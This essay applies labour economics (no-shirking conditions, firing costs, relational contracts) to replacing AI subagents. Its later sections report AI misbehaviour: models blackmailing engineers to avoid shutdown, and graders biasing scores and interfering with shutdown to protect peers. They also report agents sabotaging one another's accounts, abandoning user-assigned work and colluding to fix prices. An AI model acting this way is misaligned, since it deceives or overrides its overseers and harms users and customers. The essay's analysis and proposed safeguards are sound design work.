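Agents also fail in ways that are harder to notice than a crash, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and record its mistake as a fact. When one of Sol's notes in Liu's experiment contained a false statement, the next note repeated it 60 per cent of the time. False statements were rare in that experiment, but a single one in a shared database can mislead every agent that reads it.

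#### Retiring an agent without losing it

Intent replaces long-running agents before their context windows fill up. According to Wroblewski, a new agent starts while the old one is still running, and the two share information before the old one shuts down. Intent's agents also keep their specifications outside the context window, where other agents can read and edit them.

This overlap may avoid some of the loss that Liu found, because the successor can ask about things the old agent didn't think to mention. At cached prices, rereading 200,000 tokens to answer a question costs $0.04, plus the price of the answer. An owner who saves the text can restart the retired agent months later for about $1.60, while an employer can seldom bring back a former worker so cheaply.

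Junior, an agent at the software company Sentry, makes more use of raw records. Before starting a task, it checks whether anyone has worked on that task before and retrieves the related transcripts. Its developer says Junior's memory has noticeably reduced its token use. Like the account of Intent, this is a developer's report without a controlled comparison.

### Keeping the record instead of the agent

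The evidence so far favours relying on records for stability rather than on keeping the same agent. An agent that is kept may still forget what it learned, and replacing it may lose nothing important if its successor can read the full history. Written procedures gave the shops that Ton and Huckman studied part of this advantage, but a shop cannot record everything its employees see and do.

Charging an orchestrator for each replacement does not encourage it to keep good records. Suppose bringing a successor up to date costs $1.60 with a full record and $10 if it has to repeat earlier work, but the orchestrator counts only the $1.60. An $8.40 charge would correct its decision when there is no record, but would discourage useful replacements when there is one.

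The owner could charge the orchestrator for deleting records rather than for dismissing agents. Saving every record automatically would be even simpler, because the orchestrator would have no decision to make. Storage is cheap, but confidential material may have to be deleted, and somebody has to correct false or outdated entries.

A full record also becomes too long to read. At 25,000 tokens per assignment, the record of 40 assignments fills a one-million-token context window and costs $8 to read at full price. Beyond that point, a successor has to search the record or rely on a summary. Liu's experiment covered only eight short lives, so it does not show how well this would work on a long project.

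The orchestrator still has good reason to keep an agent that is in the middle of a hard problem. The agent's cached context is cheap to reread, and a brief for its replacement would leave out whatever the agent has not yet worked out. Replacing the agent makes more sense once it has solved the problem and written down the answer, or once its context has begun to hinder its work.

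## The threat of dismissal as an incentive

Good records reduce what an owner loses by replacing an agent. In human employment, the possibility of being replaced gives workers a reason to work hard. A charge that makes dismissal rarer may weaken this incentive.

### The no-shirking condition

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models employers who cannot watch their workers all the time. Each worker either makes an effort, which is as unpleasant as losing e in wages per month, or shirks and produces nothing. The employer catches shirkers at a rate of q per month and dismisses them. Cutting their wages instead would give them more reason to shirk.

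Jobs also end for other reasons, such as a move to another town, at rate b. An unemployed person receives income w̄ and finds a new job at rate a. The interest rate is r.

Let J be the value of having a job and U the value of being unemployed, counting all future income and effort. A shirker saves e each month but risks losing J − U at a rate of q. Making an effort is therefore at least as good as shirking when

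q(J − U) ≥ e.

The difference J − U depends on the wage w. An employed person who makes an effort is better off by w − e − w̄ each month than an unemployed one. This advantage lasts until the first loses the job or the second finds one, and later months count for less because of interest, so

J − U = (w − e − w̄)/(a + b + r).

Combining the two gives the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ w̄ + e + (e/q)(a + b + r).

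The first two terms make up for the lost unemployment income and the effort. The last term is a premium that makes the job worth keeping.

Suppose unemployment income is 1,000 a month and effort costs the worker 200 a month. The employer catches shirkers at a rate of 0.2 a month, so catching one takes five months on average. Jobs end for other reasons at a rate of 0.02 a month, and the interest rate is 1 per cent a month. Finding a new job takes four months on average, so the job-finding rate, a, is 0.25. Shirking saves the worker 200 a month, so to deter it the job must be worth at least 200/0.2 = 1,000 more than unemployment. The wage must then be at least 1,000 + 200 + 1,000 × (0.25 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 1,480 a month, of which 280 is the premium.

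Some evidence suggests that such premiums work. Acemoglu's lecture slides *Efficiency Wages* (2024) describe a 1991 study by Cappelli and Chauvin of a car manufacturer that paid the same wage at all its plants. The plants had fewer disciplinary dismissals where other local employers paid less, and workers therefore had more to lose by being fired. However, a plant that pays well for its area can also choose more reliable applicants.

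### When a dismissed worker finds a new job at once

Dismissal is a weaker threat when a dismissed worker can find a new job quickly. In the example, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is 1,480 if finding a new job takes four months, 2,230 if it takes one month, and about 5,600 if it takes a week. An employer whose workers each produce 2,500 a month can't afford to prevent shirking if dismissed workers find new jobs in less than about 24 days.

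If a dismissed worker finds an equally good job immediately, J and U are the same and no wage is high enough to deter shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz use this result to explain why unemployment persists. When all employers raise wages to discourage shirking, they hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes the threat of dismissal effective. Shapiro and Stiglitz consider this a significant source of unemployment, but not the only one or even the most important.

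Other losses can have the same effect as unemployment. A dismissed worker may have to pay to look for a new job or to move, or may lose the benefit of skills that only the old employer valued. Dismissal can also damage a worker's reputation, although the model rules this out by assuming that all workers are identical.

### How firing costs weaken the threat

In the slides, Acemoglu asks what happens if a firm dismisses only some of the workers it catches shirking. Under the no-shirking condition, if it dismisses half of them, the rate of dismissal for shirking falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which doubles the premium and raises the necessary wage from 1,480 to 1,760.

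A firing cost gives the employer a reason to tolerate mild shirking. Suppose a worker's shirking costs the employer 100 a month. With a monthly interest rate of 0.01 and jobs ending for other reasons at a monthly rate of 0.02, the total loss has a present value of 100/0.03, or about 3,300. If dismissal costs 4,000, the employer does better to keep the worker. It would still dismiss someone whose shirking cost 150 a month, because the present value of that loss is 5,000.

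Severance pay weakens the threat of dismissal even if the employer always carries it out. If a worker dismissed for shirking receives 500, the job has to be worth 1,500 more than unemployment, instead of 1,000, to deter shirking, and the necessary wage rises to 1,620.

Across a whole economy, there is also an opposite effect. Shapiro and Stiglitz favour a small tax on labour turnover, because fewer separations mean fewer vacancies and a longer wait for anyone who loses a job. In the example, about 7.4 per cent of workers are unemployed. If that share stayed the same while jobs ended half as often, the average wait would double to eight months and the necessary wage would fall to 1,345. A single firm with its own firing cost gets none of this benefit.

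### An experiment with dismissal barriers

*Institutions and Contract Enforcement* (Falk, Huffman and MacLeod, 2008) tested how job protection affects effort in a laboratory experiment with 408 students. In each session, seven participants acted as firms and ten as workers for 18 periods. A firm could hire one worker per period, so at least three workers were always unemployed. The firm offered a fixed wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 10, but the worker could choose any level after accepting. Each extra unit of effort earned the firm 10 and cost the worker at most 3. Firms could make an offer to everyone or to one particular worker, so a firm and a worker could stay together over several periods.

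When firms were free to change workers, they almost always rehired those who had made maximum effort and dropped those who had made little. Effort averaged 8.4 in relationships that lasted at least two periods. In other sessions, a firm that hired the same worker twice in a row could no longer end the relationship or lower the wage. Under this rule, effort in lasting relationships averaged only 5.5, and the market produced 52 per cent of the greatest possible gains from trade, compared with 64 per cent without the rule.

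Much of the drop came in the second period of a relationship, as soon as the protection began. In that period, 54 per cent of workers reduced their effort with the barrier, compared with 23 per cent without it. In the first period, effort was about 0.6 points higher with the barrier, after adjustment for pay and the effort requested. Workers had more to gain from a second offer, so they tried harder to get one.

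The barrier hardly changed the average length of a relationship, which was about six periods with or without it, but it produced more very short relationships and more very long ones. With the barrier, about 23 per cent of firms never kept a worker for a second period, compared with 9 per cent without it. Workers who gained protection left in only 3 of 283 cases. A designer who measured only the average tenure of subagents could likewise miss a large effect.

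Firms recovered most of the lost effort when they could promise a bonus and decide whether to pay it after seeing the worker's effort. They usually rewarded good work, and average effort in lasting relationships returned to 8.2 despite the barrier to dismissal. However, they had to pay larger bonuses for the same effort than firms that could also dismiss workers. In the published version, Falk, Huffman and MacLeod (2015) report that bonuses completely offset the barrier's negative effects. Firms that could pay only fixed wages adapted by raising pay over the course of a relationship.

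The threat of dismissal was only one reason people worked. In the last period, when dismissal no longer mattered, 36 per cent of rehired workers in the sessions without a barrier or bonuses dropped from maximum to minimum effort, but others continued to work hard in return for a generous wage.

The barrier in the experiment was a ban on dismissal, so an ordinary firing cost should do less damage. The experiment also left out changes in demand and differences in ability, which are much of what job protection is meant to insure people against.

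### Absence before and after probation

New employees at a large Italian bank showed a similar change once they were protected from dismissal. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, followed 858 of them for a year. The bank could dismiss them at will during a 12-week probation, after which the law gave them strong protection. An earlier summary of the research, *Absenteeism and employment protection* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2004), reports that absence due to illness rose from 0.68 per cent of working time during probation to 1.50 per cent afterwards, or from about 1.6 to 3.6 days in a year of 240 working days.

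The increase remained after adjustment for season and branch. Absence jumped when probation ended, whereas it would have risen gradually if new employees were taking more time off as they learned what their colleagues do. The jump was clearest among men.

Ichino and Riphahn also compared workers in Germany, where public employees gained near-complete protection from dismissal once they were 40 and had served for 15 years. These employees missed about 5.8 per cent of working days, compared with 4.2 per cent for similar workers in private firms. This comparison is weaker, because people who choose and stay in public jobs may differ from private workers in ways the data do not record.

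More absence does not always mean less useful work. Ichino and Riphahn point out that people who come to work ill may infect their colleagues or take longer to recover. Some of the extra attendance during probation may therefore have been harmful, and few people could keep their absence that low for a whole career.

### How security can encourage investment and candour

Effort and attendance are also easier to measure than other things that job security might improve, such as the investment in firm-specific skills that Becker described or the innovation that seemed to follow American laws against dismissal in bad faith.

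Security may also make people more willing to admit mistakes. Suppose a worker has made a serious error and would lose 1,000 if dismissed. If the worker reports the error, there is a 50 per cent chance of dismissal, so the expected cost is 500. If the worker hides it, there is a 20 per cent chance that the employer will find out and dismiss them, so the expected cost is only 200. Increasing the loss from dismissal raises both expected costs in proportion, so the worker is still better off hiding the error.

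An employer can weaken the incentive to hide errors by promising not to dismiss anyone for an error they report. People can then report errors without risking dismissal, but can still be dismissed for errors they hide. This supports protecting people who report their errors, rather than imposing a general firing cost.

### What a subagent could lose

The no-shirking condition assumes that a worker dislikes effort and would be worse off after dismissal. A subagent usually earns no wage and does not continue after dismissal to experience a loss. Dismissing it also does not prevent another copy of the same model from starting work elsewhere immediately. The difference J − U is therefore zero or has no clear meaning.

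Subagents can still do less than their task requires, for example by stopping before all the tests pass. But the cause must lie in the model's training, instructions or context, which a designer can work on directly.

The threat of replacement can still motivate the company that supplies the agent. Suppose a vendor could save $500 a month by secretly giving a client a cheaper model, and the client would notice and leave at a rate of 0.25 a month. Under the condition q(J − U) ≥ e, the vendor will keep its promise only if keeping the client is worth at least $500/0.25 = $2,000 more than losing it. A client may put up with the cheaper model if switching is expensive, so replacement costs weaken the threat much as they do in human employment.

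Dismissals can also influence later versions of a model through training. If a developer trains a model on records of past assignments and treats each dismissal as a failure, the training will favour whatever behaviour avoided dismissal, which may be careful work. But if orchestrators often dismiss subagents that report problems, the training will also favour hiding problems. The developer can reduce this risk by scoring the work itself and giving credit for accurate reports of failure.

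### How models react to news of their own replacement

Some models have reacted to news of their replacement with harmful actions rather than the extra effort that the threat of dismissal is supposed to produce, even though they had no wage or career at stake. In experiments on agentic misalignment published in 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown.

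Anthropic reports on its alignment research blog that later versions of Claude did substantially better on the original blackmail scenarios. A wider search through simulated workplaces still found agents that altered records or concealed a code change.

The scenarios were fictional and unusual, so they do not show how often an ordinary subagent would react badly to replacement. Improvement on a well-known test may also not extend to new situations. An owner can limit the danger by not relying on the departing agent's cooperation. For instance, the system could automatically save the agent's record and withdraw its access to files and tools before the agent receives any notice of the replacement. The successor could then check the agent's handoff note against the saved record.

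### Whether an orchestrator will dismiss another agent

A replacement policy also depends on an honest assessment of the subagent. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication of an earlier study by Potter and colleagues, tested whether models give one. In some tests, a model graded work by another agent that deserved a low grade, knowing that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. The model also had access to a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

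The five models in the main replication biased their assessments in favour of the other agent even when the relationship had been bad, and more strongly when it had been good. In other scenarios, models sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical.

The researchers then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent, so the effect does not seem to be loyalty among AI systems. The models may have learned a more general reluctance to harm a colleague.

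The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, and it confirms the direction of the effect better than its size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. More reasoning made the behaviour more common in that model but less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Within one family of models, the smaller models generally showed more of the behaviour.

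This bias works like a hidden firing cost. If an orchestrator overrates its subagent's success rate by 5 percentage points, a successor that is 5 points better will look no better, and the orchestrator will keep the subagent however many tasks remain. An additional fee would make this worse. The bias may also grow with tenure, because a persistent subagent has time to build a good record with its orchestrator.

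Replacing a subagent is milder than the shutdowns in these tests, some of which involved losing the other agent's model weights. So an orchestrator may be less reluctant to end one running copy of a model that remains in use. A designer could test this by having the same model grade the same work twice, once when a low grade leads to replacement and once when it has no consequences. If the grades differ, the designer could base replacement decisions on automatic tests, or on a grader that is not given the subagent's history or the purpose of the grade.

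### Dismissal for cause

Human employment law usually treats misconduct differently from other reasons for dismissal. Under the rules Ichino and Riphahn describe, a German employer could dismiss someone for misconduct, for reasons such as ability or health, or because of business needs. Even the most protected public employees could lose their jobs for severe misconduct. Larger Italian firms could dismiss a worker who had clearly failed to fulfil the contract.

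These exceptions preserve the threat of dismissal where it is most useful. In the earlier example, severance pay of 500 for shirkers raised the necessary wage from 1,480 to 1,620. If the law denies severance pay to people dismissed for shirking, the wage can return to 1,480, and people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own can still receive it. The exceptions also let an employer quickly remove someone who endangers colleagues or customers.

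Misconduct is hard to prove. Shapiro and Stiglitz discuss a scheme in which workers give the employer a deposit, which they lose if they are caught shirking. The employer would be tempted to accuse them falsely and keep the deposit, and outsiders can rarely observe effort well enough to settle the dispute. Exempting dismissals for misconduct from firing costs creates a similar temptation, so the law usually requires evidence.

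Collecting evidence and defending it in court can restore much of the cost of firing. In Italy, a larger firm that lost its case owed the worker full pay for the length of the dispute, typically at least a year. With a monthly wage of 1,480 and a 30 per cent chance of losing, the expected cost of a one-year dispute is about 5,300, even if the worker did misbehave.

A fee for replacing subagents needs a similar exemption. Suppose a faulty subagent has a 0.5 per cent chance per task of deleting data worth $500, an average loss of $2.50 per task. With three tasks left, the expected loss is $7.50 and a replacement actually costs $1.50, so the orchestrator should remove the subagent. A $10 fee would raise the apparent cost to $11.50, and the orchestrator would keep the subagent until the end. If the fee came out of a limited budget, the orchestrator might be unable to remove the subagent.

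A designer can avoid this by separating stopping an agent from replacing it. Stopping should never carry a penalty, and a human or a security system should be able to do it without the orchestrator's agreement. Pausing a subagent does little harm, so the owner can act on a suspicion and look for proof afterwards.

The exemption needs a definition of cause. One failed task is weak evidence about an agent, and if it counted as cause, an orchestrator could use such failures to excuse every replacement. Evidence from outside the orchestrator would be more reliable, such as a security alert, an attempt to disable a check or a false report that tests had passed. An honest report of failure should not count as cause.

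Some orchestrators would still claim the exemption without good reason. But a needless replacement wastes only $1.50 in the example, while a faulty subagent could destroy $500 worth of data. The owner can therefore grant the exemption immediately and review a sample of claims later. This policy would be harder to justify if a false accusation took away a person's livelihood.

A fault may also lie in the model or the instructions rather than in one agent's context. Every copy then has the fault, and starting another does not remove it. If 100 copies are running, a $10 fee per replacement would add $1,000 to the cost of removing them all, so the exemption should cover every agent that shares the fault.

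## Cooperation between partners who can leave

The threat of dismissal disciplines only the worker. Employers also make promises that no court will enforce, such as a bonus for careful work, and may break them once the work is done. In economics, a relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value the future of the relationship. A charge on replacement might support such agreements by making it more expensive to abandon a partner.

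### When an informal promise holds

MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, restate a condition they first published in 1989. A supplier can do careful work at a cost of c. The client can see how good the work is but could not prove it in court. Let U and Π be what the supplier and the client expect from the next period onwards if both keep the agreement, and Ũ and Π̃ what they expect if it breaks down. The discount factor δ is today's value of one unit received next period. The agreement can hold only if

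δ[(U − Ũ) + (Π − Π̃)] ≥ c.

The right-hand side is the supplier's temptation, the c it saves by doing nothing. The left-hand side is the total the two would lose if the relationship ended, and how they divide it does not matter. If the supplier receives most of the future gains, the prospect of losing them is enough to keep it working, as in the no-shirking condition. If the client receives most of them, it can promise a bonus for good work and will pay it to keep the supplier.

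Suppose careful work is worth 100 a month to the client and costs the supplier 40. If they separated, they could earn a total of 50 a month, so staying together gains them 10 a month. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future gains are worth 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 90. This exceeds the supplier's cost of 40, so the agreement can hold. If other partners become easier to find and the outside total rises to 58, the gain falls to 2 a month and the future gains are worth 18, which is less than 40. One side or the other would then break the agreement, even though careful work is still worth more than it costs.

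A fee paid to a third party could help, unlike severance pay from one side to the other, where one gains what the other loses. If whoever broke the agreement had to pay 25 the following month, the left-hand side would rise from 18 to 0.9 × (20 + 25) = 40.5, just above the temptation of 40. In this example, however, the relationship the fee would save is worth only 2 a month more than parting.

In 2003 Jonathan Levin extended the theory to work whose results depend partly on luck. As MacLeod and Malcomson summarise it, the best scheme for such work is a single bonus for any result above a set threshold. Levin also showed that two sides in a good match can carry on after one breaks a promise, under terms that give all the future gains to the other.

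The condition also gives a client a reason to hide its alternatives. According to *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), a client with the stronger bargaining position may want to understate its outside option to make its promises believable, and then refuse to pay. A company with a cheap replacement agent ready to start would be in this position.

### Betraying one partner and finding another

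The example used fixed numbers for the outside options. But the alternative to one relationship in a market is usually a similar relationship with another partner, so the value of leaving depends on how well everyone else cooperates.

Suppose people meet in pairs and choose in each round whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If only one cooperates, that person loses 2 and the other gets 5. If neither does, each gets 0. After each round, either can leave and immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about the past. The discount factor is again 0.9, which could also stand for a 90 per cent chance of another round.

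If cooperation earns each partner 3 per round, and each round is weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If partners could never separate, the threat of no further cooperation would easily deter betrayal. But someone who can leave can betray their partner for 5 now and start cooperating with a new one in the next round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. Betraying a new cooperative partner every round is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. Once everyone reasons this way, nobody cooperates and they all get 0. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2009) conclude in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that if everyone follows the same rule, cooperation requires an initial period of building trust.

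Now suppose each new match costs K. Betraying once is worth 5 + 0.9(30 − K), which is no better than staying if

K ≥ (5 − 3)/0.9 ≈ 2.22.

This cost can come from a delay in cooperation rather than a fee. Suppose new partners do not cooperate in their first round, and then cooperate for as long as both keep doing so. A new relationship is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is 3 less than an established one, and this difference exceeds the necessary cost of 2.22. Someone who betrays an established partner gets 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, less than the 30 from staying. Neither partner gains by cooperating alone in the first round, which would lose 2, or by leaving straight after that round, which would mean going through another one like it.

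If partners can also cooperate a little, they can waste less. A first round worth 0.78 to each partner, instead of 0, makes a new relationship worth 27.78 and reduces the cost of starting again to 2.22. Ghosh and Ray (2023) prove in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that when the start-up cost is simply lost, no rule can give new partners more than this.

People who care less about the future need a longer trial. With a discount factor of 0.6, a trial of one round without cooperation is too short, but two rounds are enough. Below 0.4, no trial is long enough. A trial also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. They will not cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. An orchestrator that hires another company's agent for a fixed list of tasks has this problem.

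#### Gifts, slow starts and slow searches

Several economists developed the idea of start-up costs in the 1990s. Ghosh and Ray (1996) and Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, studied relationships that begin with little cooperation. Carmichael and MacLeod (1997) studied gifts, such as an expensive engagement ring, which have to cost the giver more than they are worth to the recipient. Otherwise, two people who exchanged gifts would lose nothing, and each could do the same with their next partner.

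Slow searches have the same effect. In the example, if someone without a partner has no more than about a 56 per cent chance of finding one in each round, cooperation can begin in the first round without any gift or trial. If that chance rises to 90 per cent, betraying a partner is worth about 31.7, and cooperation breaks down. Better search tools can therefore leave everyone worse off when there is no other penalty for starting again.

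Business practices in places with weak courts fit this theory. Ghosh and Ray describe lenders in Pakistan who start new clients with a small "testing loan". When political violence disrupted the Kenyan flower trade, rose exporters cut promised deliveries less for clients they had dealt with for longer. The exporters may have had other reasons to favour old clients, but they also had more to lose by disappointing them.

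### Why new partners may skip the trial

If everyone else requires a trial round, two new partners do better by skipping it and cooperating immediately, which gets them 30 each instead of 27. Neither will betray the other, because a partner who leaves still faces a trial with someone else. But if every pair skips the trial, starting again with a new partner carries no penalty and cooperation collapses.

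Kranton's solution to this problem, like Ghosh and Ray's, relies on people often being unsure about a new partner. If some people care only about the present and will always betray, a new pair has its own reason to start small, because a low-stakes round reveals a cheat before much is at risk.

Cheats also make leaving a reliable partner less attractive. Suppose a first round allows only full cooperation or none, and 70 per cent of strangers will cooperate. Someone who betrays a new stranger every round gets 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average, more than the 3 from a lasting relationship. If only 50 per cent will cooperate, the average falls to 2.5 and staying is better. In Ghosh and Ray's model, cooperation that new pairs would not renegotiate exists only if the share of patient people is below a threshold.

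An initial period without cooperation is not always necessary. Rob and Yang (2006), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, study a population of people who always cooperate, people who never do, and people who do whichever benefits them more. The last group may cooperate from the first round, because they want to keep good partners and identify bad ones early.

*Efficiency and Diversity in Voluntarily Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2006), an earlier version of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's work, shows that a mixture of strategies can help even if everyone has the same preferences. Some people begin to cooperate one round earlier than others, and those who wait exploit them once and leave. The risk of meeting such a partner makes starting again less attractive, so the population needs shorter trials on average and does better than if everyone waited.

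### When a bad name is easy to replace

In these models, nobody knows a stranger's past. Public records would solve much of the problem, unless people could escape a bad record by changing their name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this loophole in internet auctions and forums, where creating a new identity takes only a few keystrokes.

In one model, a large group of people meet in random pairs. After each round, a share of them leaves and newcomers take their place. Everyone can look up everything done under a given name. If names are permanent, people can refuse to cooperate for one round with anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and cooperation is almost complete. If people can change names freely, someone who cheats can come back as a newcomer.

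The group can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who sometimes betray them. This gives members a reason to keep an old name with a good record. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the arrangement loses about α/(2 − α) of the greatest possible benefit, where α is the share of members who leave each round. The loss is about 5 per cent if members stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) and rises to about 11 per cent if they stay for five (α = 0.2).

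The dues also fall on honest newcomers, because members can't distinguish them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, members could trust all newcomers under a rule that everyone stops cooperating for good after the first betrayal. But under that rule, a single mistake or malicious member would end cooperation for everybody.

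An entry fee seems fairer, but the same fee matters more to some people than to others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, members stay for ten rounds on average and gain 1 from each round of cooperation and another 1 from a betrayal. Wealthy members care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. To stop a wealthy member from cheating and returning, the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111. A poor member gains only about 10 from joining, so they would stay out. In a market for AI agents, a fee high enough to deter a well-funded fraudster could likewise keep out a small developer.

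Friedman and Resnick prefer giving each person one certified pseudonym per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. People can still use other names, but nobody trusts those names. Cheats can therefore no longer start afresh, honest newcomers don't have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust, and members keep their privacy.

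### Lasting relationships in an experimental market

In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) compared experimental markets with and without outside enforcement of contracts. Buyers could make an offer to the whole market or privately to a particular seller.

When a third party enforced the contracts, most trades were one-off deals that began with public offers, and participants didn't care who they traded with. Without enforcement, the vast majority of trades began with private offers, and the two sides shared the gains equally. Buyers punished poor quality by ending the relationship, which strongly affected behaviour. Participants paid nothing to change partners, so long relationships can develop without a firing fee.

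Brown and colleagues also found that successful relationships had high effort and generous sharing "from the very beginning". This does not fit a theory in which everybody has to start with a period of low cooperation, although buyers may have been generous early on to test the seller.

In a follow-up experiment, *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2005) made shirking more tempting by setting up a market with more jobs than workers, so a worker who shirked could always move to a firm that had not seen it. Effort stayed high because firms paid workers who had performed well more than the going rate. Workers would have lost this extra pay by leaving, so it worked like a start-up cost. In a 2004 draft, Brown and colleagues report that stronger competition for workers did not weaken relational contracts at all.

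Some of the human participants may have worked hard out of fairness, as some did in the last period of Falk and colleagues' experiment. A designer cannot assume that software agents will do the same.

### Which AI agents have this problem

The theory applies to agents that work for different owners, can gain by cheating each other, and keep the same identity long enough to suffer for it. Suppose a company's orchestrator hires a testing agent from an outside vendor. The vendor could save computing time by skipping tests that are hard to check, and the company could reject good work to avoid paying. If either can return the next day under a new name, neither has much reason to be honest.

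In this case, the relationship is between the two owners, and it can continue even if the vendor runs a new copy of its agent for every task. A fee for each new copy would raise the price of ordinary work without changing the vendor's incentive to cheat.

Copies that pursue the same owner's interest don't need a start-up cost to deter betrayal. In the example with payoffs of 3, 5 and 0, when one agent betrays the other, it gains 5 and the other loses 2, for a total of 3, while cooperation gives them 6. An owner who receives both amounts loses by the betrayal, so the copies have no temptation to betray each other. Making each new subagent go through a round without cooperation would waste 6. A small first task may still be useful for testing the quality of a new model or a new set of instructions, though not for deterring betrayal.

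Copying also changes what a vendor gains by leaving. A vendor that can run unlimited copies can accept a new client while keeping the old one, so betraying the old client frees no capacity. Betrayal would gain the vendor 5 now and lose it a relationship worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. This deterrent is weaker if clients are scarce, because a betrayed client goes back to the market and may hire the same vendor under another name.

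### How current models treat their peers

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh warned that agents may not behave like the people in economic models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives some evidence on this. Anthropic found that its models work well with other agents when they can use them like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble treating them as separate, long-lived peers with their own goals.

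In one experiment, agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game described above. They all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which cut their rewards sharply. Agents that run the same model tend to make the same choices, so they can all quickly make the same bad decision. A market in which most agents run the same few AI models may lack the variety of partners that supports cooperation in Rob and Yang's model.

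#### Three agents with conflicting instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same server for four hours. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. The agents had incompatible instructions, so sharing a model did not prevent this.

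Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent took control by force before giving it back. A LessWrong post on the research, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, points out that it is unclear whether this cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained the model for it.

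These truces are not relational contracts in the economists' sense, because the agents could not choose other partners. The truces also had a downside for users, because in several runs Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers gave up the job their users had assigned. A user may prefer this to sabotage, but would probably rather have an agent that stops and asks.

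#### Sharing code and detecting lies

Anthropic also asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes and merged few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them the CEO, made little difference.

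An agent has to recognise a bad partner before it can decide to leave. In a further test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent received no warning but could detect the lies by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent. Older models may therefore be poor at the kind of judgement that relational contracts depend on.

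#### Cooperation against the client

Lasting cooperation between agents can also harm other people. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

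An agreement to fix prices is also a promise that no court will enforce, and it holds under the same condition as an honest one. Anything that keeps agents with the same partners for longer may therefore help them collude. For this reason, a client that buys from several agents may want to replace one occasionally.

### Alternatives to a firing fee

A firing fee is a poor way to prevent betrayal in the game with payoffs of 3, 5 and 0. If the fee falls on whoever leaves, a betrayer can avoid it by staying until the partner leaves, and the victim then pays it. The table compares this fee with other measures, each at a level that could deter betrayal if the betrayer bore it.

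| Measure | Cost to a betrayer who starts again | Cost to an honest person who has to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 2.22 for leaving | 0 if the partner leaves first | 2.22 when leaving a betrayer |
| Fee of 2.22 for each new match | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| One trial round | 3 | 3 |
| Trial round only for those without a good record | 3 under a new name | 0 if the new partner also has a good record |

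A fee for each new match is hard to avoid, and it uses up no resources if the market returns the money to its members. However, someone has to collect it, and it can keep out small developers. A refundable bond, like the deposit that Shapiro and Stiglitz discuss, costs honest members nothing in the end. But it needs a central authority to judge who misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick note that people on the internet often distrust such authorities.

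A trial round needs no outside authority. A client can begin with a small job whose failure would do little harm, and learn something about the agent's ability from it. But both sides lose real work each time they start with a new partner, even when neither has done anything wrong. Businesses under time pressure may also skip the trial, and if many do, it stops deterring misconduct.

A record that an honest agent can take to its next client avoids most of this loss. The record may not have to be fully reliable. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* adds letters of recommendation to Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model. Partners can write one once they have begun to cooperate. Nobody can verify what the letter says, but its existence shortens the trial with the next partner.

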